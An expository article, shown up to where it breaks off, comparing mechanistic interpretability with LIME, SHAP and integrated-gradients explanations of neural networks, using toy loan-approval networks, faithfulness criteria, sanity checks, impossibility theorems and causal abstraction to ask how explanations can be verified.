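# Mechanistic interpretability as a source of verifiable explanations of neural networks, compared with surrogate and attribution methods

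## What would make an explanation of a neural network verifiable?

Neural networks learn from examples, so the people who build one can say how they trained it but usually not how it arrives at a particular output. The most common methods for explaining outputs work largely from outside the network. An analyst fits a simpler model to the network's outputs, or scores each input feature for its share in a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability instead looks for the parts inside the network that cause its behaviour and studies how they do so.

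It is much easier to produce an explanation than to check whether it is right. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either never evaluated whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. The sample is small, but all the respondents had used explanation methods.

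### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. It is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most important such function here is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples.

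An activation is the value a unit or layer takes when the network processes a given input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every activation, and can also overwrite one and run the rest of the computation. An intervention means setting an input or activation to a chosen value and observing the effect on the output.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector then passes through all the layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each position in the text is the residual stream. With h for the stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

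h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention module, Attn, consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which move information between positions. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can draw on, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using these weights, maps the result back to full size, and adds it to the stream at the query's position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and projects the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each possible next token.

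Each component only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything the heads and MLPs have contributed so far. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main reason transformers lend themselves to mechanistic study, since a researcher can single out one head's contribution, remove it, and see what changes.

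### Explanations from outside and from inside

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to another model's outputs, either near one input or overall, such as a short decision tree that mimics a credit-scoring network. An attribution method scores each input feature by its contribution to a prediction. It might show a rejected credit applicant that debt counted heavily and age hardly at all. The categories overlap. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) lists the popular method LIME under both because it fits a linear model around one input and takes the scores from that model. SHAP, also popular, is an attribution method.

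Mechanistic explanations identify parts inside the network. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions. Such an analysis typically produces a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour.

Probes fall between these approaches. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wa + b), where a is the activation vector, W and b are learned, and g converts the result into a prediction. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain enough information to predict the property, but the network may never use it. Activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a sufficiently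 flexible probe may compute the property itself from loosely related signals. Barez and colleagues do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability under their criteria.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of the standard vocabulary for judging explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does to reach its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

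They also give a thought experiment to show that better user performance does not establish an explanation's faithfulness. In it, a system supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, which would improve their decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Ratings by human readers do not establish faithfulness either, because readers who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

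Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured something close to this gap. They showed 28 participants a yes/no question and the answer from the language model GPT-4. Participants then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question, first without and then with the model's own written explanation. With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Participants sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

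Such explanations can still be informative. When Hong and Roth gave the same task to language models acting as judges, the explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases a test on the idea that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. The test is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning because the observer is scored on predicting the model's output, including its mistakes, and gets no credit for knowing the right answer.

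A useful check must be able to refute the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this requirement and adds that the check must rest on something the explanation cannot shape. Its cautionary example is a pair of networks, one that turns activations into text and one that rebuilds the activations from that text. The pair could reconstruct the activations very well through a private code that means nothing to a human reader, so a good reconstruction score would be little evidence that the text explains anything.

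Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it won't match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. That is easier to answer than whether the explanation is faithful or not.

### One loan rule, two networks

A toy example illustrates the difference between behaviour and mechanism. A lender asks whether an applicant has a steady income (x1) and whether they have low debt (x2). Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

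Network A has one hidden unit and computes

A(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Network B has two hidden units, u = ReLU(x1) and v = ReLU(x1 − x2), and computes

B(x1, x2) = u − v.

| x1 | x2 | Output of A | u | v | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the four possible binary inputs, networks A and B both approve exactly those applicants who have a steady income and low debt, but they compute the decision differently. A adds up the two favorable signs and approves only when both are present. B starts from income alone and cancels the approval if debt is high. An explanation method that uses only the outputs on these four inputs cannot distinguish A from B.

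A and B differ at (0.5, 0.5), where A outputs 0 and B outputs 0.5. This could matter if, say, the lender's software filled in unanswered questions with 0.5. A black-box query at that point would also reveal the difference, but only if one knew to try it. Looking at the hidden units helps by showing which point to query.

For other pairs of networks, no such query exists. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two networks: one has four noisy units that feed back into one another, and the other passes the signal along a single chain. The two have identical input–output behaviour at the delay when the answer appears, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit as well would give odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials on average, and recording all four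 units would do so after about four.

Differences of this kind also occur in networks that nobody designed to differ. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

These results cast doubt on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in many faithfulness tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method that explained A and B differently on the four binary inputs would count as unfaithful. That is acceptable to someone who only wants to know which answers lead to approval, because their question is about behaviour. But if the explanation is supposed to describe how the network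 computes its answer, it is wrong to call the method unfaithful for this reason.

### Three grades of verification

Output matching is the weakest grade. The checker runs the explanation and the network on the same inputs and counts how often they agree. For surrogate models, this score is usually called fidelity. The rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low" matches networks A and B on all four inputs. This is good evidence about how well the rule predicts their outputs on those inputs and others drawn the same way, but no evidence that either network contains a step corresponding to the rule.

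The next grade, intervention prediction, requires an explanation to predict what will happen when someone changes an internal part of the network. If v in network B cancels approvals for applicants with high debt, then holding v at zero should change the output for (1, 0) from 0 to 1, and it does. The rival explanation, that B works like A and has a single unit that detects both conditions, gives no reason to expect this change, because holding A's hidden unit at zero makes the output 0 for everyone. This one intervention is therefore enough to choose between the two explanations. In large networks, researchers often replace an activation with its value from another run, which is called activation patching.

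Interventions also expose the weakness of probes. Suppose B had a third unit, w = ReLU(x2), whose outgoing weight was zero. A probe could read low debt from w perfectly, even though changing w would not affect the output.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate the limits of intervention evidence with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither finding shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack. A null result is also hard to interpret, because a second pathway may take over when a researcher disables the first.

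Formal proof, the third grade, replaces a sample of inputs with a guarantee over a stated set, which may be infinite. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this to circuits. In one of their definitions, a circuit is robust over an input region if, for every input z in the region,

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance chosen in advance and everything outside the circuit stays at fixed values. Their reason for wanting this is that a circuit can match a network at every tested point and lose the match after a very small change to the input. For networks built from ReLU units, verification software can in principle settle such questions exactly.

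The toy networks are small enough to compare by hand for all values of x1 and x2 from 0 to 1. B equals the smaller input, because x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) is x2 when x1 is larger and x1 otherwise. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, A gives 0, so the gap between the networks is the smaller input, which is at most half the sum and therefore at most 0.5. If x1 + x2 is more than 1, the gap is 1 minus the larger input. The larger input is then above 0.5, so the gap is below 0.5. A and B therefore never differ by more than 0.5 on these inputs, and no smaller bound holds because they differ by exactly 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5).

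This proof is only about outputs, not v. The same is true of the table above, which is a complete proof that A and B agree on the four binary inputs. A proof can make a claim about behaviour more certain, but the claim is still not about mechanism. Hadad and colleagues' second definition does concern the inside of the network. It requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's, for each of a set of reference inputs, while the parts outside the circuit take any values they could reach on inputs from the region. In effect, the proof then covers a continuous range of interventions.

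## How do surrogate and attribution methods work, and where do they mislead?

Of the 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 70.6% used feature attribution, more than any other kind of explanation method, and they named 16 techniques. When asked why they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or documentation and 29.4% cited rigorous research backing. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are enough to show the main ideas.

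### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The method works on any classifier that returns a score. It first rewrites the input as a list of ones, one for each word in a text or each patch of similar pixels in an image. It then takes four steps:

1. Set random subsets of the ones to zero, which deletes those words or greys out those patches.
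2. Run the original model on each altered input and record the output.
3. Give each altered input z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where σ controls how fast the weight shrinks.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using these weights and at most K features.

The fitted model g is a surrogate model for the original model f near x, and its slopes are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses g to minimise

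Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros for z, and Ω is a penalty that rules out models with more than K features.

Nothing guarantees that g is close to f. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so nonlinear, even near x, that no linear explanation is faithful. The features g uses may also be unable to express the reason for a prediction. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of present and absent patches will explain why. A user can at least measure how well g matches f on the altered inputs, which is the output matching described in the previous section.

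### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from the Shapley value of cooperative game theory. Suppose someone reveals the input features to the model one at a time and notes how much the output changes at each step. The change that a feature brings depends on which features came before it, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For M input features forming a set F, the attribution of feature i is

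φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S of F that leave out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S.

Most models can't run with features missing, so a method has to define v(S). One option is to set the missing features to fixed values, called a baseline. Lundberg and Lee instead define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. To estimate it, they often assume the features are independent, so that they can fill in the missing values from other rows of the data.

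For a given v, Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus v(∅), the output with no features known. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its attribution doesn't fall. LIME's usual weights are chosen by rule of thumb, and the resulting attributions violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make the same kind of linear fit return the Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP.

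### The two loan networks again

The lender's networks from the previous section, A and B, approve the same applicants by different steps. For an applicant with a steady income and low debt, (1, 1), and the baseline (0, 0), revealing income first leaves the output at 0, while revealing it after low debt raises the output from 0 to 1. Income's average contribution is therefore 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for low debt. Both networks get the same explanation because the calculation uses only the outputs at the four binary inputs, where A and B agree.

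A LIME-style fit does no better. Switching off features of (1, 1) produces the same four inputs, and an equally weighted linear fit to them is

g(x1, x2) = −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2.

Its predictions are −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, where the true outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The fit explains two thirds of the variance (R² = 2/3). LIME's distance weights would change these numbers in the same way for A and B.

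Other baselines give other Shapley values for the same applicant:

| Baseline (income, low debt) | A: income, low debt | B: income, low debt |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Compared with someone who has a steady income and high debt, the applicant's approval is due entirely to low debt. Each of these answers is correct for the reference point it uses. In the last row, the attributions differ between the networks because B already outputs 0.5 at that baseline, which leaves only 0.5 to divide among the inputs. But the attributions still don't show how either network reaches its answer.

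### Integrated gradients

Gradient attribution scores each input feature by the slope of the network's output with respect to that feature. It fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the method attributes none of the change to x.

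Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example this gives 1, the full change. In general the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, far fewer than exact Shapley values need when there are many features. (The loan networks make a poor illustration here, because the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along a crease in B where the gradient is undefined.)

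Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms that the straight line is the natural path. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. The choice between this method and SHAP is still partly a matter of taste. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

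One of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get identical attributions. They reason that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so the steps in between are an implementation detail. Attributions that satisfy this axiom therefore can't verify claims about which steps a network uses to compute its answer. LIME and Kernel SHAP have the same limitation because they use only the network's outputs, so their explanations of two such networks would be the same apart from sampling noise.

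### Signs, correlated inputs and retraining

For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its value minus its average. Suppose higher income always raises a credit score. An applicant with below-average income will then get a negative SHAP value for income, which is easy to misread as "income lowers the score".

This kind of misreading is common. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, such as which features customers prefer. In simulations where the true relationship was linear, the attributions usually failed to match the true effects and often had the wrong sign, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. Dividing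 each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean reduced the problem but did not remove it. These results mainly count against using the methods to learn about the world, which their inventors did not promise they could do.

Correlated inputs can distort attributions even when the question is only about the model. Suppose a network outputs x1 and ignores x2, and the two inputs are always equal in the data, both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), Lundberg and Lee's expected output given the known features is 0.5 if neither feature is known and 1 if either is. The increase of 0.5 is therefore split equally, and x2 gets 0.25 even though the network never uses it. If the missing values are drawn independently instead, x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0, which is correct for this network. But drawing them independently means running the network on combinations like (0,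 1) that never occur in the data, where a trained network's output may be arbitrary.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models can rely on either input, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from model to model. The core proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

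*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) similarly finds that, in practice, models with matching predictions get different SHAP attributions. The models may use their inputs differently, so this need not be an error in SHAP. It does make an explanation of one model weak evidence about another that makes the same predictions.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

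The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. On news text, most pairs put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both scored patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 across single pixels.

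Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about resolving such conflicts, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value measures the effect of replacing features with reference values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a short protocol for checking whether a conflict is real. The analyst checks that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, compares their baselines and treatment of missing features, and measures the approximation error of each. The disagreement is evidence about the methods only if all of these match.

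Approximation error matters in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated SHAP runs on the same prediction gave different explanations, even when the model was highly confident. Better estimation did not eliminate the differences. A model's owner can also sometimes manipulate its explanations to look harmless.

### Randomisation tests

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests for methods that produce saliency maps, images showing the score of each pixel. The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its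 maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which maps the influence of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

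Integrated gradients fell in between. Randomising the top layers brought the correlation between the old and new scores almost to zero. But the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the shape of the input appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a good explanation.

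A failed sanity check is harder to interpret than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks and highlighted the right object, which suggests that its original failure depended partly on the images. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), Binder and colleagues found in 2023 that some similarity scores stay deceptively high because structure from the input survives the randomisation.

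Recent retests show both the use of the test and this difficulty. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests an image transformer, the maps from integrated gradients changed more than those of any other method after full randomisation, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 to the originals. The model's own built-in explanation seemed barely to change, with a similarity of 0.963, yet the overlap between its top tenth of patches and the original top tenth was only 0.109, about what chance would give. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps from a method called SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of an image classifier were randomised, although another similarity measure fell to around 0.5. Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because it shows that an attribution depends on the weights, but the attribution could still be wrong.

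### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can answer simple "what if" questions about a model, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to that feature at all. It treats each question as a statistical test between two hypotheses, with only the attribution as evidence.

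Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also needs two conditions:

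- The feature takes a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks qualify.

Under these conditions, for any way of turning the attribution into a verdict,

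specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the rate of correct verdicts when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the rate when the second is true. Both are taken in the worst case over the models that fit the hypothesis. Flipping a coin already reaches the upper bound on the two rates combined, so no such method can guarantee better results.

An example with one feature, baseline 0 and input 1 shows why. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Let one model be f(x) = x. Let another rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then fall with slope −1, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both get an attribution of 1, but a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The general proof constructs pairs like this for any two local behaviours and any attribution value.

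A worst-case theorem does not show whether networks trained in practice behave so badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. To get the true answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near the level of random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images.

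The theorem has limits. Attributions do determine a linear model's behaviour, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The most practical remedy is to change the feature and rerun the model. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, the task is to find out whether a 5% change to any of ten pixels under a watermark moves the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms.

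Misreading attribution scores can affect decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival because their Shapley values were near zero. A value near zero does not in general support that conclusion. Removing the criterion and recalculating the survival measure would test it.

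### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Many of the most widely used language models are available only through an interface that returns text and perhaps a few probabilities. Researchers who want to look inside a model therefore often study an open one and hope their findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their "surrogates" are independently trained models that stand in for the target model, not simpler models fitted to its outputs.

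The main test used 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a passage of text. For each model, the researchers recorded the log-odds of its answer, which measure how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. They measured agreement between two models with r², the share of variation in one model's numbers that can be explained by a linear function of the other's.

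Median agreement between models was 0.718 on predictions but only 0.451 on the effects of deleting sentences. Shuffled effects gave 0.175 and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so 0.451 is well above noise and well below what is attainable. When the researchers deleted single words, agreement fell to 0.168. Part of the gap between predictions and effects comes from models agreeing on which answer is right. The gap disappeared among questions whose correct answer was "false", where the medians were 0.407 for predictions and 0.429 for effects.

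Across five open models of different sizes, average attention to each part of the prompt had a median agreement of 0.904. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, attended to the same text as the larger ones. But one model's attention accounted for almost none of the variation in another's deletion effects, with a median r² of 0.002. Two models can therefore attend to the same sentences and still depend on different ones for their answers. These attention scores combine many heads and layers, so particular heads may still matter.

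One model can stand in for another more accurately on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence gave Qwen's own answer the strongest support, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the rest, it was right 47% of the time. These results cover only questions with a fixed set of answers. Open-ended writing, which is most of what people use these models for, would need a different measure.

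### What changing the inputs can establish

Deleting a sentence from a prompt and rerunning the model is a controlled experiment. The change in output is the causal effect of that deletion for that prompt, and measuring it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Karimi likewise classes questions about how a model responds to changed inputs as causal questions about interventions. Many of the failures above arise later, when a method compresses many such measurements into one score per feature and a reader treats the score as the answer to a different question.

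An advantage of these methods is that they need little access to the model. LIME and Kernel SHAP require only the ability to run it. Integrated gradients also requires the model's gradients, but no theory of what its parts do. An auditor who can't see a vendor's weights can still test whether changing an applicant's postcode changes the decision. The main technical risk is that an altered input may be so unlike real data that the model's response to it is little evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

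Direct tests also show that the methods can find the right inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words per document, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of them. They also showed that an explanation can expose a bad model. One classifier distinguished "atheism" from "Christianity" newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, but it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers.

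Another experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies with wolf photographs that all had snow in the background. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had learned enough to reject the classifier without knowing anything about the hidden units that responded to snow.

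## What does mechanistic interpretability claim to add?

Mechanistic interpretability depends on access to a network's weights, which lets researchers experiment on the steps between input and output as well as the input. Its central claim is that they can test a hypothesis about how the network computes its answer by experiment, much as they can test whether an applicant's postcode changes a lending decision.

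### A causal model with a known graph

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, a rule that calculates each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the external inputs. Its causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Researchers in most sciences have to infer this graph from data, but a neural network's program specifies it. The variables are the activations, the rules are the formulas for each layer, and the input distribution covers whatever behaviour someone wants to explain, such as answering arithmetic questions. In network B from the lending example, arrows run from x1 to u, from x1 and x2 to v, and from u and v to the output.

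In a causal model, an intervention replaces the rule that determines a variable's value with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. According to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), researchers can measure and set a neural network's variables exactly, which nobody can do with the small-scale variables of weather, brains and economies.

In an obvious sense, researchers know all the low-level causal facts about a network before they start interpreting it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives an extreme example. A printout of every calculation the network performs on an input x is a formal proof that the network outputs y for that input. Such a printout exists for every network, but it is far too long to help anyone.

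People want a description with fewer variables, such as "this unit cancels approvals for applicants with high debt". The graph does not determine that description, because it does not specify which units belong together, which differences between activation values matter, or what the resulting variables mean.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

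A model-level explanation covers the network itself and leaves out the surrounding system, which may include a method for sampling words, a search tool or other models. People mostly deal with whole systems, and an account of the network alone may not explain what the system does.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. An ontic explanation of a neural network has to refer to things present in the network's computation.

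A causal-mechanistic explanation describes each step from cause to effect. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" is instead an explanation by general law. The causal-mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod. A SHAP value is not a causal-mechanistic explanation because it relates an input to an output without describing any step in between.

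Falsifiable means, as the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) puts it, that the explanation yields testable predictions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information. Copying in activations from elsewhere must also be able to make the network process an input as if it had the property when it does not. Unit w, which recorded low debt but had an outgoing weight of zero, meets only the first criterion.

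### Do networks contain explanations?

The definition assumes that there is something in the network to find, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is. In their view, a network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, so its internal computation is itself an account of how it gets from input to output. They call the ideal version of this account the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it correctly gives the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs.

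Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their claim with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. According to this argument, the success of scientific theories at predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They apply it twice. First, a network's success on new data is a reason to think that its internal structure corresponds to something in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations layer by layer, and those activations pass the tests for representation, that success is a reason to think the explanation is roughly right.

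The argument makes it plausible that successful networks contain structure worth looking for. It gives weaker support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique, because two incompatible explanations might predict the same activations equally well. It also does not show that people could understand what they found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat that as a separate conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism. They consider some form of it necessary for the field to succeed but offer no argument that it is true.

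### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues supply a formal test of whether a simple algorithm describes a network. Treat the network as a low-level causal model L and the algorithm as a high-level causal model H. An alignment between them has two parts:

- Each variable X of the algorithm gets its own group of network units, Π_X. The groups do not overlap, and some units may belong to none.
- A function π_X translates the activations of that group into a value of X.

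Together these functions define a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. Write Solve(L_i) for the values that all the network's variables take under intervention i. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

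Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that has a prediction attached. It uses two inputs, a base b and a source s:

1. Run the network on s and record the activations of Π_X.
2. Run the network on b, but set Π_X to the recorded values.
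3. Do the same in the algorithm, giving X the value it has for s while everything else starts from b.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

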